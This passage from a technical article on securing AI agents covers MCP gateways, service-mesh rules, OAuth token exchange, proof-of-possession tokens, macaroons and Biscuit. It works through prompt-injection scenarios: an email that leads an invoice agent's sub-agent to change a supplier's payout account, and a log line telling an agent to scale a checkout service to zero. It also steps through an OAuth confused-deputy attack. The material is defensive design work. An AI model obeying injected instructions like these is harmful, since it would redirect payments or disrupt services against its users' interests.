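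These tricks work only if the client misbehaves. Prompt injection usually doesn't cause that, because the model chooses the tool and ordinary code writes both the header and the body. In the invoice attack, the header would correctly name `update_payout_account`, so a gateway could reliably refuse that tool to the invoice agent. The header wouldn't help the gateway stop the sub-agent, which is allowed to use that tool.

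The arguments might distinguish the attacker's call, but the revision exposes them only in part. A server's developer can mark a parameter, which clients must then copy into a header. Only strings, integers and Booleans qualify, which excludes an amount such as 1049.50 unless the tool takes it in cents or as text. The account number would qualify, but the proposal advises against marking sensitive parameters because proxies and logging systems along the way can read headers. A gateway that needs the account number will generally still have to parse the body.

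The gateway also has to check the protocol version. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, the official TypeScript library by default accepts both the new revision and 2025-era traffic at one address. In older requests, the header and body aren't guaranteed to agree. The specification recommends that a gateway with rules based on the headers reject these requests, but doing so cuts off any agent whose software hasn't been updated.

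The same revision removed protocol-level sessions, so each request now carries everything a server needs to process it. This makes it easier to evaluate each request independently, as a strict reading of zero trust requires. But it also means the gateway has no protocol session linking the sub-agent's call to the email the invoice agent had just read. A rule that depends on what an agent has read needs some other component to keep that record and pass it along.

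### Gateways that read arguments

Some gateways are designed for this protocol, including agentgateway, an open-source proxy for traffic between agents, tools and models. According to Istio's *Use agentgateway*, Istio can use it as a waypoint in place of its usual proxy, so operators can apply rules about tools inside a mesh. The combination is new, and Solo.io's *Install agentgateway as a waypoint* describes that company's commercial version as alpha software that it doesn't support for production.

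*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how such a gateway could protect agents that manage a Kubernetes cluster. In one example, an attacker writes a log line telling any agent that reads it to scale a shop's checkout service to zero copies. Blocking the scaling tool would also prevent legitimate scaling, so the gateway instead sends the policy engine the agent, the user, the tool, its arguments and details of the session. The engine rejects any request for zero copies and requires a person's approval for other scaling in production. The gateway shows that person the exact arguments, and the approval is time-limited and applies only to a hash of the tool and arguments.

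This would suit Ana's company. The gateway could hold every change of payout account until a second person approved it, and an approval for one account number wouldn't cover another. The protection depends on the approver checking the number with the supplier, and Podala Narasimha warns that people tire of approving things. He also concedes that a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. He reports no measurements of how many attacks the design stops.

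In his design, the Kubernetes server that makes the change applies its own rules, which overlap with the gateway's, so an attacker with a stolen token can't get around them by contacting the server directly. The gateway also stores a hash of each tool's description and quarantines any tool server whose descriptions change, because models read the descriptions when they choose a tool, and whoever controls one can use it for prompt injection.

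### Outbound traffic and credentials the agent never holds

Mesh rules protect services inside the company, but an attacker's server has no company proxy in front of it. If an email persuades the invoice agent to send invoices to `attacker.example`, the company has to block the connection on its way out. A mesh doesn't do that automatically. In a test in Alibaba Cloud's documentation, a request from an ambient mesh reached an outside website without passing through a waypoint. Ambient Mesh's *Controlling mesh egress* explains that operators can direct outbound traffic to a gateway one host at a time by registering each outside service.

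Registering a host controls traffic only to that host, so blocking all other traffic requires a default-deny rule. Podala Narasimha uses Cilium, a networking system for Kubernetes, to let agents contact only the cluster's name service, the gateway and the language model's address. He writes the rule with hostnames because outside services change their IP addresses. He found built-in support for hostname rules on Microsoft's and Google's managed Kubernetes services but not in the standard network plugin on Amazon's, where operators have to add Cilium or force traffic through a proxy.

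An allowlist like this reduces the ways to get data out, but some remain. The agent must reach its model, and an agent that answers supplier emails must also send mail. An attacker can then ask it to attach the invoices to a reply, and the connection goes to the company's own mail service. The payout attack involves no unusual connection.

Gateways and tool servers can also hold credentials in place of the agent. In Podala Narasimha's design, tool servers fetch keys from a secret store and never return them in their output. In the Red Hat guide to Istio and SPIRE, a small helper runs beside the proxy, connects through Istio's external-authorization interface, and adds a signed identity token to passing requests. Like the AIMS rule against giving the model credentials, these designs prevent leaks but not misuse.

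A proxy that adds credentials to every matching request recreates ambient authority, because the agent sends a request without credentials and the network supplies the permission. Security therefore depends on the check made before the proxy adds the credential. For the payments service, that check needs to include the account number.

### Kagenti and Agyn

Kagenti is Red Hat's experimental system for running agents on Kubernetes. In Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026), Roy Belio describes two weeks of deploying agents on an alpha version in January. Kagenti gives each agent pod a SPIFFE identity and registers the agent with a login server, so the agent can exchange this identity for short-lived tokens. An ambient mesh handles the connections.

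Belio put his agents in one namespace, `beeai-team`, and wrote two policies. One allows connections from Kagenti's own control services, and the other lets agents in the namespace connect to each other. He also switched on strict mutual TLS, which refuses unencrypted connections. He tested the setup by sending a request from a pod in an unauthorised namespace. Ztunnel reset the connection before any HTTP exchange, so the request never reached the agent.

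This confirms that ztunnel blocked a connection from outside the namespace. It doesn't show what would happen if an agent inside the namespace acted on an attacker's text. The policies would do little in that case, because they let every workload in the namespace connect to every other. If Ana's two agents ran in the same namespace under these rules, the handoff would go through, and so would a direct connection from the invoice agent to the payments service if that service ran there too. Belio considered separation by namespace sufficient for a proof of concept, though Istio would have let him name individual agents in the policies instead.

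Belio also had trouble with HTTP rules. He says ztunnel ignores a rule that limits agents to GET and POST, but according to Istio's documentation, ztunnel denies the connection. Both may be right. Ambient Mesh's guide explains that ztunnel drops any HTTP rule from an ALLOW policy, so the policy admits nobody. It drops only the HTTP part of a DENY policy, so a ban on POST from one caller becomes a ban on everything from that caller. Each result is stricter than the operator intended. But a request needs to match only one ALLOW policy, and Belio's namespace had two others that admitted its callers. If he added the method rule alongside them, dropping it would have changed nothing, and agents could have kept using any method. Kubernetes marks such a policy as accepted and explains the problem only in a status message, so the problem is easy to miss.

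*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026), which describes an open-source platform for running agents, rejects the cluster's service mesh as "too coarse" for agents. The paper doesn't elaborate or report an experiment, but the platform's design suggests a reason. Agyn starts a separate pod for each conversation between a user and an agent, and stops it after five idle minutes by default. In Istio, all of those pods would normally share one name because they share a service account. Agyn instead gives each pod its own certificate when it starts and deletes that identity when the pod stops.

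The certificates work on OpenZiti, an overlay network of encrypted connections that runs on top of the ordinary network. A small proxy in the pod sends the agent's traffic onto the overlay, where policies restrict each agent to the services it needs. Agyn's gateway reads the agent's identity from the handshake and passes it to downstream services to identify which agent made the request. This makes it much easier to attest an identity for each session, because the program that starts the pod does so for a particular conversation. The services still have to trust that program and the gateway.

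"Too coarse" fairly describes one name shared by many users' sessions, but it is a less fair description of what a mesh can do, since an operator can already give each kind of agent its own name and write HTTP rules for it. Finer names also don't determine what an agent may do with a service it is allowed to reach.

Agyn's handling of tools is arguably more useful against a compromised agent. It runs each MCP server in its own container beside the agent, with separate files and processes, and gives secrets only to the containers that need them. Benkovich and Valkov say this ensures that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. They support the claim with the design and a feature comparison with four other platforms, rather than attack tests. A compromised model can still send a tool server requests that use the server's secret, and the overlay's policies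 never apply to these requests because they travel over the pod's internal network interface.

### Traffic that no mesh rule covers

A mesh can only apply policy to traffic that passes through its proxies. Agyn's internal traffic is one example of this limitation, and tools inside the agent's own process are another. MCP's local transport, stdio, also bypasses the proxies, because the client starts the tool server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through pipes. These messages don't carry the new headers, which belong to the HTTP transport. The mesh is not involved when a local tool deletes a file. If the tool calls the payments service, the proxy handles the connection as an ordinary request under the pod's identity, with nothing to show which tool call caused it.

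Permissive mode leaves another gap. By default, Istio's ambient mode accepts unencrypted connections from outside the mesh as well as mutual TLS from inside it, which helps companies move services over gradually. An unencrypted caller presents no certificate and so has no verified name. An ALLOW rule that names the invoice agent will still refuse this caller, but a service with no ALLOW policy will accept it, even if a DENY rule blocks particular names. Strict mode, which Belio used, removes this gap.

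Istio's *Configure waypoint proxies* tells operators to enrol a namespace, or chosen services and pods, after deploying a waypoint. Until they do, traffic bypasses the waypoint and its HTTP rules aren't applied. Even a waypoint on the path can't read a request that the agent has encrypted itself, such as one sent over the agent's own HTTPS connection to another company's tool server. The waypoint can allow or block that server by name, but a gateway has to terminate the TLS connection and read the request to find out which tool the agent is calling.

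## Carrying the user's authority in signed tokens

Mutual TLS gives the payments service the finance sub-agent's verified name, but not the name of the user behind the request. The sub-agent could put the user's name in an ordinary header, but then anyone who took over the sub-agent could claim to be acting for any user in the company. The service needs a statement identifying the user, signed by a party it already trusts, usually the company's login server.

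OAuth is the usual framework for issuing such statements. A client (here an agent) requests an access token, an authorization server issues it, and a resource server (here the payments service) accepts it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's authorization code flow when a user delegates to an agent. The invoice agent sends Ana's browser to the authorization server, where she logs in and approves the access the agent wants. The agent never handles her password. The server then sends her browser back to the agent with a short code. The agent proves its own identity, for example with its SVID, and exchanges the code for an access token.

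An access token is often a JWT (JSON Web Token), a signed list of named values called claims. The AIMS draft puts the user in the `sub` claim and the agent in `client_id`, and requires the resource server to use both when deciding whether to allow a request.

### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose the invoice agent has a token that lets it call the finance sub-agent for Ana. The sub-agent now needs a token for the payments service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how to get one. Their specification is also known as RFC 8693, after its number in the IETF's series of published documents. The sub-agent sends the authorization server a request like this:

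```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&audience=payments
&scope=supplier:read supplier:update
&subject_token=(the token from the invoice agent)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=(the sub-agent's own identity token)
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

The subject token identifies the person on whose behalf the sub-agent is asking, and the actor token identifies the program that will act. The server validates both, applies the company's policy and returns a new token. Decoded, it might contain these claims:

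```json
{
  "iss": "login.corp.example",
  "sub": "ana@corp.example",
  "aud": "payments",
  "scope": "supplier:read supplier:update",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://corp.example/agents/finance",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://corp.example/agents/invoice"
    }
  }
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the authorization server. `sub` is Ana, whose authority the token carries. `aud` is the audience, the only service that should accept the token. `scope` lists the permitted kinds of action, using names that each service chooses. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. This token lasts five minutes. The outer `act` claim names the current actor, the finance sub-agent, and the inner one names the previous actor, the invoice agent.

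A client can request several audiences and scopes at once, but every scope then applies at every audience. If the sub-agent requests two scopes at two services, the token carries four permissions, perhaps including some it didn't need. Requesting separate tokens avoids these extra permissions.

An exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels Ana's original token a minute later, the sub-agent's token keeps working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation. Kasselman and colleagues suggest a notification system for this and require recipients to stop using the affected tokens without undue delay. If the sub-agent's token lasts only five minutes, it will soon expire even without a notification.

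### Delegation and impersonation

The token above expresses delegation because it identifies both Ana and the sub-agent, in different roles. Under impersonation, the sub-agent would get a token that identifies only Ana, and the payments service would treat the request as hers. Jones and colleagues describe the impersonator as indistinguishable from the user within the rights the token covers.

Omitting the actor token results in impersonation because the server has no second party to name. Including one may still not produce delegation, because the authorization server can choose whether to issue a token that names both parties. Delegation is better for agents. After the invoice attack, a log based on an impersonation token would record Ana as having changed the supplier's account. The service also couldn't apply a rule that the sub-agent may do less than Ana, because it would have no actor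 to check.

A related claim, `may_act`, names a party allowed to become the actor. If Ana's token contained a `may_act` claim for the finance sub-agent, the authorization server could use it to refuse an exchange by any other program. This requires knowing in advance which programs the task will need, but an agent often determines that during the task.

### Earlier actors in the chain

The inner `act` claim records that the request to change the account came through the invoice agent, which reads mail from strangers. The handoff itself had lost this information. A cautious payments service might want to refuse account changes when that agent appears anywhere in the request's history.

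Under RFC 8693, a service that applies access control may consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Prior actors are "informational only", so they can appear in a log but can't affect the decision.

The authorization server has more discretion because the invoice agent is still the current actor in the token that the sub-agent presents for exchange. The server can therefore refuse to issue `supplier:update` based on that token. A company that wants rules about who handed work to whom should enforce them at the exchange. But if a third agent came between these two, the invoice agent would be a prior actor by the time any agent requested access to payments.

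A service reading a chain of actors has some reason to be cautious about older entries. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a draft extension, points out that the service depends on the latest issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully, since the earlier parties haven't signed anything it can check. The draft adds separately signed evidence for earlier hops. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to preserve and validate the path across successive exchanges. Both are early proposals.

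Even a perfectly verified delegation chain wouldn't include the attacker, because he passed no authority to anyone. The service could only infer his influence from the fact that the chain includes an agent that reads outside email.

### Permissions that the user and the agent share

Once a token names both Ana and the sub-agent, the payments service can require that both have permission. Red Hat calls this the permission intersection:

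$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}$$

Suppose Ana may perform six operations in the payments service: view suppliers, change payout accounts, schedule payments, approve payments, download statements and close the month. The finance sub-agent may perform four: view suppliers, change payout accounts, schedule payments and retry failed payments. When the sub-agent acts for Ana, it may perform only the three operations on both lists. It can't approve payments for her because it lacks that permission, and it can't retry failed payments for her because she isn't allowed to retry them.

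Ben is a clerk who may only view suppliers and schedule payments. When he uses the same sub-agent, it can perform only those two operations, so it can't change a payout account. The intersection therefore stops the invoice attack if the email reaches Ben. Like any check of the user's permissions, it doesn't stop the attack if the email reaches Ana, who is allowed to change payout accounts.

The token's scope can reduce the three operations further. Ana asked only for a summary of invoices, so a token that matched her request would have no `supplier:update` scope, and the attack would fail. Choosing the scope is difficult, however. If the sub-agent's code requests whatever the next tool call needs, the attacker's instruction determines the scope, and the server grants it because Ana and the sub-agent are both entitled to it. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the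 user's task, which they call the mission, into specific permissions before the agent requests any, but their draft doesn't include a method for doing so. Ana's protection depends on this translation, which would have to happen before the agent opens her inbox.

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that combines token exchange with the intersection. Alice, a user who belongs to the engineering and finance departments, asks an agent called `summarizer-tech` to summarise a document. She has already logged in through Keycloak, an open-source login server, and her request carries the token it gave her. AuthBridge, a sidecar in front of the agent service, intercepts the request and exchanges her token at Keycloak for a new one that names both Alice and the agent. The agent service receives the request with the new token, which it forwards to the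 document service. The document service checks the token's signature and requests a decision from a policy engine.

The engine's policy gives `summarizer-tech` access to finance and engineering documents, so Alice can use it for both. `reviewer-ops` can access engineering and admin documents, but Alice can use it only for engineering. `summarizer-hr` can access only human resources documents, so it can read nothing for her. An agent with no entry in the policy has no permissions, whatever its name.

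The agent's developers don't write the token exchange code, so they can't introduce mistakes in it, and an operator can narrow an agent's permissions without redeploying it. But AuthBridge exchanges the token as the request arrives, before the model has chosen any documents. The new token can therefore reflect Alice and the agent she picked, but little of what the agent then decides to do.

Red Hat's sample token also swaps the two names, putting the agent in `sub` and Alice in `act`, which under RFC 8693 would mean that Alice is acting for the agent. The intersection of the two lists is the same either way, but a rule that applies only to actors would be applied to Alice instead of the agent, and an investigator reading the logs would mistake who acted for whom. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to represent delegated actors across the several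 kinds of token in use, and mistakes like this are an argument for it.

### What a thief can do with a token

Suppose a log records the sub-agent's token for the payments service, and an attacker reads the log two minutes after the token was issued. The harm the attacker can do depends on how the company has restricted the token.

If the token is a plain bearer token with no audience, the attacker has three minutes to use it at any service that accepts the company's tokens and recognises its scopes.

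RFC 8707, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, limits where a token can be used. The client puts the address of the service it wants to call in a `resource` parameter, the authorization server records that service as the token's audience, and other services reject the token. An attacker who obtains a token for the payments service can still use it there, but nowhere else. Audience restriction gives more protection against a dishonest recipient. If the sub-agent calls a currency converter run by a criminal, the converter receives a token that works only for currency conversion, so the criminal can't use it at the payments service.

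RFC 8705 ties the token to a certificate. The sub-agent requests its token over mutual TLS, and the authorization server stores a SHA-256 hash of the sub-agent's certificate, called a thumbprint, in a claim named `cnf`. The payments service later hashes the certificate it sees on the connection and accepts the token only if

$$\mathrm{SHA256}(\text{certificate on this connection}) = \text{thumbprint in the token}.$$

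The attacker doesn't have the sub-agent's private key, so he has to connect with another certificate or none, and the comparison fails.

This check is stricter than mutual TLS alone. An attacker who controls another workload in the cluster has a valid certificate, so with mutual TLS alone he can send a stolen token to any service that accepts connections from that workload, but comparing thumbprints stops him. Red Hat writes that a stolen token can't bypass mutual TLS, which is true of an attacker outside the company. It lists RFC 8705 among AuthBridge's standards, but for letting clients log in with their certificates, not for tying tokens to those certificates.

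Thumbprints complicate two arrangements from earlier sections. SPIRE replaces an SVID about every half hour, and a new certificate has a new thumbprint, so an agent has to fetch new tokens after each renewal. If a gateway terminates the TLS connection, the payments service receives the gateway's certificate instead of the sub-agent's. The gateway then has to check the thumbprint itself or pass on the original certificate in a way that the service trusts.

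DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), defined in RFC 9449, avoids the second problem by putting the proof in a header. The token contains a hash of the client's public key. With each request, the client sends a statement signed with the matching private key, which covers the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. An attacker who finds the token in a log can't sign a new statement, but if the log also recorded the old one, he can try to replay both. To prevent that, the service must either check identifiers and expiry as it does for WIMSE's proof tokens, or require the statement to include a fresh random value that the service chose.

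A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, so a service that didn't check for replayed proofs might accept an old proof with a new account number in the body.

The thief can also try to exchange the token for others at the authorization server. Jones and colleagues warn that a server which doesn't authenticate its clients lets anyone with a stolen token do this, so a leak at one service could spread to several. If the server requires the sub-agent's credentials, the thief can't exchange the token without them.

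Sender-constraining does little against an intruder who can run code inside the sub-agent's container, because the intruder can sign with the sub-agent's key. It also does not stop the invoice attack, in which the sub-agent presents its own token over its own connection.

### Transaction tokens

An access token with the scope `supplier:update` covers any supplier and any account number until it expires. Inside a large service, one request may pass through a dozen smaller programs, and an attacker who finds the token in a crash dump from any of them can use it to start a different transaction. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the service exchange the access token for a transaction token before passing the request on internally.

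A transaction token contains the details of one transaction, such as its amount, along with information about the caller and a unique identifier, all added by the issuer. Services later in the call chain can then reject a request whose details don't match the token. The token is short-lived and doesn't work as an access token, so someone who steals it can't use it to start a new transaction.

This would stop a compromised program inside the payments service from replacing a genuine account number with its own. For Ana, when the token is issued matters more. If the service creates the transaction token when the sub-agent's request arrives, the token will carry the attacker's account number, protected from alteration, all the way to the database. The token would protect her only if someone had checked the number before the issuer recorded it.

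### Crossing to another company's authorization server

So far one authorization server has issued every token. Suppose the payments service belongs to a bank that runs its own authorization server and doesn't accept tokens from Ana's company. The IETF's method for this is identity chaining. The sub-agent first exchanges its current token at the company's server for a signed grant addressed to the bank's server. It then presents the grant there and receives an access token for the payments service.

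The bank's server has to trust the company's server and be able to identify Ana among its customers' employees. It also decides for itself what she may do. A variant of the method starts from the proof of login that Ana's identity provider (the service where employees sign in) has already issued, so she doesn't have to log in again at the bank. This is convenient for companies that use many outside services.

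An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization offers the same convenience. According to the security vendor SlashID, it became stable on 18 June 2026 and moves consent from the user to the company's identity provider. Administrators are probably better than busy employees at deciding which agents may connect to which services. But they decide once for everybody, and Ana no longer sees a consent screen where she might have noticed something odd.

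A client that uses several authorization servers is also exposed to mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who controls one server tricks the client into sending it a code that an honest server issued. The MCP revision of July 2026 tells servers to include their name in the response and requires clients to compare that name, when present, with the name of the server they meant to use. The revision's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also forbids clients from reusing credentials from one server with another.

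### Tying Ana's approval to a grant

Many agent programs stop before a risky tool call and ask the user to confirm it. Ana might see "Update supplier details?" and click yes. Kasselman and colleagues hold that her click doesn't authorize the call by itself and has to lead to a grant from the authorization server, which makes the final decision.

The payments service can't detect Ana's click. It receives only a request from the sub-agent, and a compromised sub-agent could send the same request without asking her. The draft suggests CIBA (Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication), a protocol in which the agent asks the authorization server to contact the user directly, for example through an app on her phone. If Ana approves, the server issues a token. The agent can't fake her approval because it never passes through the agent.

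This protects better against a dishonest agent than against a deceived one. The sub-agent in the invoice attack would follow the proper approval process, and Ana's phone would show her a request to update a supplier she knows. As with approvals at a gateway, she needs to see the new account number, and the resulting token should be valid only for that number. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension supports this by letting the client request authorization for structured details, such as a payee's account, instead of a broad scope.

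CIBA doesn't fit agents perfectly. Kasselman and colleagues note that it assumes the client starts the process, but the need for confirmation may arise partway through a task, perhaps several services away from the agent Ana is using. They say this may need further design work.

### MCP's rules for tokens

Many agents will first use these standards through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software libraries. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, nevertheless makes authorization optional. HTTP servers that support authorization should follow its OAuth rules, while local servers that use pipes should instead take credentials from their environment.

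An MCP client must send its access token with every request. When it asks for a token, it must include the `resource` parameter from RFC 8707, even if the authorization server doesn't support that parameter. The MCP server must check that each token was issued for that server. The MCP specification uses bearer tokens, and its list of standards includes neither RFC 8705 nor DPoP, so a thief can use a stolen token at the server it was meant for until the token expires. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short token lifetimes to limit the damage.

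The scope rules start with least privilege but let a token's permissions accumulate. A client should start with the few scopes it needs. If it later tries something that requires more, the server can refuse and list the missing scopes, and the client should ask for a new token. That request must include the scopes it asked for before, so that the client doesn't lose permissions it still needs. A long session that began with reading invoices can therefore end with a token for everything the agent has accessed. However, each increase goes through the authorization server, which can ask Ana to approve it. An injected instruction to change a payout account would trigger a request for more scope if no earlier task had needed that permission.

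An MCP server must also never forward a client's token to another service. If the sub-agent calls the company's finance tools server with a token issued for that server, and the tools server passes the same token to the payments service, the payments service has to accept a token issued for another service, which defeats audience restriction. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a thief can then use the tools server as a relay for tokens stolen elsewhere, clients can avoid the tools server's limits by calling the payments service directly, and the payments service's logs may record the wrong source for a request. Kasselman and colleagues also call forwarding an antipattern.

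The tools server must instead get a separate token from the authorization server that protects the payments service. MCP doesn't require that token to carry Ana's identity. If the tools server checks her token, discards it and then calls the payments service with its own all-suppliers credential, it complies with the ban on forwarding but is still a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Kasselman and colleagues recommend token exchange for this step, which keeps Ana in the new token's `sub` claim so that the payments service can still check her permissions.

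### A confused deputy in the login flow

A tools server can also become a confused deputy before any agent makes a call. Suppose the finance tools server gives agents access to an outside bank. The bank doesn't let new programs register themselves, so the tools server uses one fixed client ID there for everyone. But the tools server lets any MCP client register automatically. *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on this arrangement, which would go as follows.

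1. Ana connects her agent to the bank through the tools server and approves the access on the bank's page. The bank's authorization server leaves a cookie in her browser that records her consent for the tools server's client ID.

2. The attacker registers a client of his own with the tools server and gives his own web address as the place to send authorization codes.

3. He sends Ana a link that starts a login for his client.

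4. Ana clicks. The tools server sends her browser to the bank with its usual client ID. The bank finds the cookie and skips the consent page.

5. The tools server completes the login by sending an authorization code to the attacker's address.

6. The attacker trades the code for an access token at the tools server and uses the bank's services as Ana.

Ana consented to one agent, but the bank can only record consent for the tools server as a whole. The tools server then uses that consent for a stranger. This is a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense, and it can happen without a language model or prompt injection.

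The other rules in this section don't prevent this attack. The attacker's token has the right audience because the tools server's own login process produced it, and nobody forwards a token. MCP also requires PKCE, in which a client chooses a secret when it starts the login and must present that secret to redeem the code. This stops someone who intercepts another client's code, but here the attacker started the login and chose the secret.

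The tools server has to ask for Ana's consent itself. MCP requires such a server to record which clients each user has approved and to check that record before sending anyone to the bank. For a new client, the server must show a page with the client's name, the access it wants and the address that will receive the code. It must also reject any address that doesn't exactly match the registered one. Cloudflare, which hosts MCP servers, also tells developers to show their own consent page first.

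The July revision deprecates automatic registration. The replacement uses a web address as the client's ID, and the client publishes its details there. The attack still works on servers that support the old method, and the consent page would probably still be necessary under the new one, since an attacker can publish a web page too.

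## The case for tokens that lose authority at every hop

When the finance sub-agent exchanges a token under RFC 8693, the authorization server can give it fewer permissions than the invoice agent had or, if company policy allows, the same permissions or more. *Delegation Without Trust* describes a common but worse practice in which an agent passes one broad, long-lived credential to every sub-agent and tool. According to the paper, the existing standards are mature, but no standard profile combines them so that authority has to shrink with each delegation.

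Some engineers favour tokens with built-in attenuation. Anyone who holds such a token can add restrictions before passing it on, and the recipient can't remove them.

### Macaroons

The best-known design predates AI agents. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token for cloud services that contains a list of conditions, called caveats. A service grants a request only if the request satisfies every caveat.

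Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. Suppose the invoice service has a secret key $K$ and issues Ana's agent a macaroon with a random identifier. The agent restricts it to reading, then restricts it again to one invoice before handing it to the sub-agent. The signatures are:

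$$
\begin{aligned}
s_0 &= \mathrm{HMAC}(K,\ \text{identifier})\\
s_1 &= \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0,\ \text{“operation = read”})\\
s_2 &= \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1,\ \text{“invoice = 1042”})
\end{aligned}
$$

Each signature is the key for the next one, and the macaroon contains only the latest. The invoice agent holds $s_1$, so it can compute $s_2$ without contacting anyone. The sub-agent receives $s_2$. To remove the invoice caveat it would need $s_1$, which it can't recover from $s_2$. If it deletes or edits the caveat's text, the invoice service will detect the change when it recomputes the whole chain from $K$ and compares the result with the signature in the macaroon.

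This protection works only against parties that never had the wider macaroon. If both agents run in one process, or a log recorded the wider macaroon, the sub-agent may be able to use $s_1$ directly.

A caveat can restrict anything the service can check about a request, including its arguments. It can also require proof from another service. Suppose the company wants the payments service to accept a new account number only after an approval service confirms that Ana agreed to it. The program adding the caveat chooses a random key $r$. It encrypts one copy, together with the condition, for the approval service, and another under the macaroon's current signature, which the payments service can recompute. Once Ana approves, the approval service issues a second macaroon, called a discharge, whose chain of signatures starts from $r$. The payments service recovers $r$ and uses it to verify the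 discharge, even if the two services have no other relationship. The agent also has to bind the discharge to the original macaroon, so that a fraudulent service that receives the discharge can't reuse it elsewhere.

On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while one RSA signature, a common type of public-key signature, took 458. HMAC is fast enough that services can issue macaroons that last only seconds.

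The main drawback is that a service needs $K$ to verify a macaroon, and anyone with $K$ can forge one. If Ana's grant had to work at both the invoice and payments services, the two services would have to share $K$, and an intruder at either could forge grants for both.

### Biscuit

Biscuit lets a holder narrow a token's authority, as macaroons do, but uses public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without being able to forge one. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives another reason for the design. A macaroon caveat is a string of bytes, so each developer has to invent a way to write and test conditions. Biscuit provides a language for this, based on the logic language Datalog. The Eclipse Foundation now hosts the project, which released version 6.0.0 of its software in June 2025.

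A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. According to Biscuit's library documentation, each signature covers a block and the public key that will verify the next one:

$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_i}\big(B_i \,\|\, p_{i+1}\big)$$

The login server signs the first block, $B_0$, with its long-term private key $k_0$. It also generates a temporary key pair, includes the public key $p_1$ in what it signs, and sends the private key $k_1$ with the token. The invoice agent uses $k_1$ to sign a new block, generates another pair, and passes on the new private key $k_2$ instead of $k_1$. The sub-agent can add a block with $k_2$, but it can't remove the invoice agent's block without $k_1$. Biscuit's specification also allows a sealed token, which nobody can narrow further.

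### Ana's grant in three blocks

Ana's request for a summary of her invoices could produce this token:

```
// Block 0: signed by the login server
user("ana@corp.example");
right("invoices", "read");
right("suppliers", "read");
right("suppliers", "update");

// Block 1: added when Ana asks for the summary
check if resource("invoices"), operation("read");

// Block 2: added by the invoice agent for the sub-agent
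check if invoice("1042");
check if time($t), $t < 2026-10-07T09:05:00Z;
```

Suppose the sub-agent looks up invoice 1042, as its part of the summary requires. The invoice service represents the request as facts: the resource is `invoices`, the operation is `read`, the invoice is 1042 and the time is 09:02. The service allows the request because all three checks pass and Block 0 contains the necessary right.

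The attacker's email then leads the sub-agent to try to change the supplier's payout account. The payments service describes that request as an `update` to `suppliers`. Block 0 includes that right because Ana has it, but the check in Block 1 fails. One failed check invalidates the token for that request. A rule requiring only that Ana and the sub-agent both have the permission would have allowed the change.

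The sub-agent can't fix this by appending a block containing `right("suppliers", "update")`. The service evaluates its own policies in the context of the first block, so later blocks can't add rights. The failed check would also still apply.

As with a token's scope, this protects Ana only if trusted code adds Block 1 before the invoice agent opens the inbox. After that, the invoice agent can't pass on permission to change accounts, even if the attacker fully controls its model. The payments service must also refuse the sub-agent's older standing credential, or the sub-agent can use that instead.

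Suppose Ana had asked the agent to keep supplier details up to date from her email. Block 1 would then have to permit updates, and the attacker's account number would pass. A check could name the one permitted account number, but someone would have to get that number from a source other than the email.

A Biscuit token is also a bearer token, as Delafargue (2021) notes in the documentation for a Haskell version. A thief who copied this one could read invoice 1042 until 09:05. To prevent that, the invoice agent could add a check on the caller's SPIFFE ID, which the service would verify through mutual TLS.

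### Narrowing by the holder or by an issuer

An agent holding a macaroon or Biscuit token can narrow it without contacting the issuer, whereas token exchange requires an issuer to create each narrower token. Birgisson and colleagues prefer to let the holder narrow the token because this avoids a round trip to the issuer. The agent can also keep delegating when the issuer is down, which is useful if it starts dozens of sub-agents that each run for a few seconds.

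Macaroons and Biscuit prevent a recipient from widening a token, but they don't require the sender to narrow it. A framework can pass the same token to every sub-agent, giving each one the full grant, and still comply with both formats. An authorization server that issues the tokens, however, can enforce narrowing by refusing any exchange that requests more authority than the receiving agent's job requires.

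Revocation is harder with holder-made tokens because the issuer doesn't know how many exist. Biscuit's documentation excludes revocation from the project's goals because revocation requires a record outside the token. But every narrowed token still contains the earlier blocks and their signatures, so a service with a list of revoked signatures can reject every token that contains a revoked block. Tokens made through RFC 8693 have no built-in link to the tokens they were derived from.

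Macaroons can use a caveat that requires a fresh discharge from a revocation service. The company can then cancel a grant within seconds, but agents can't use the grant while that service is down, so the company loses much of the availability it gained from offline delegation. Short token lifetimes have a similar drawback, because agents must keep returning to the issuer.

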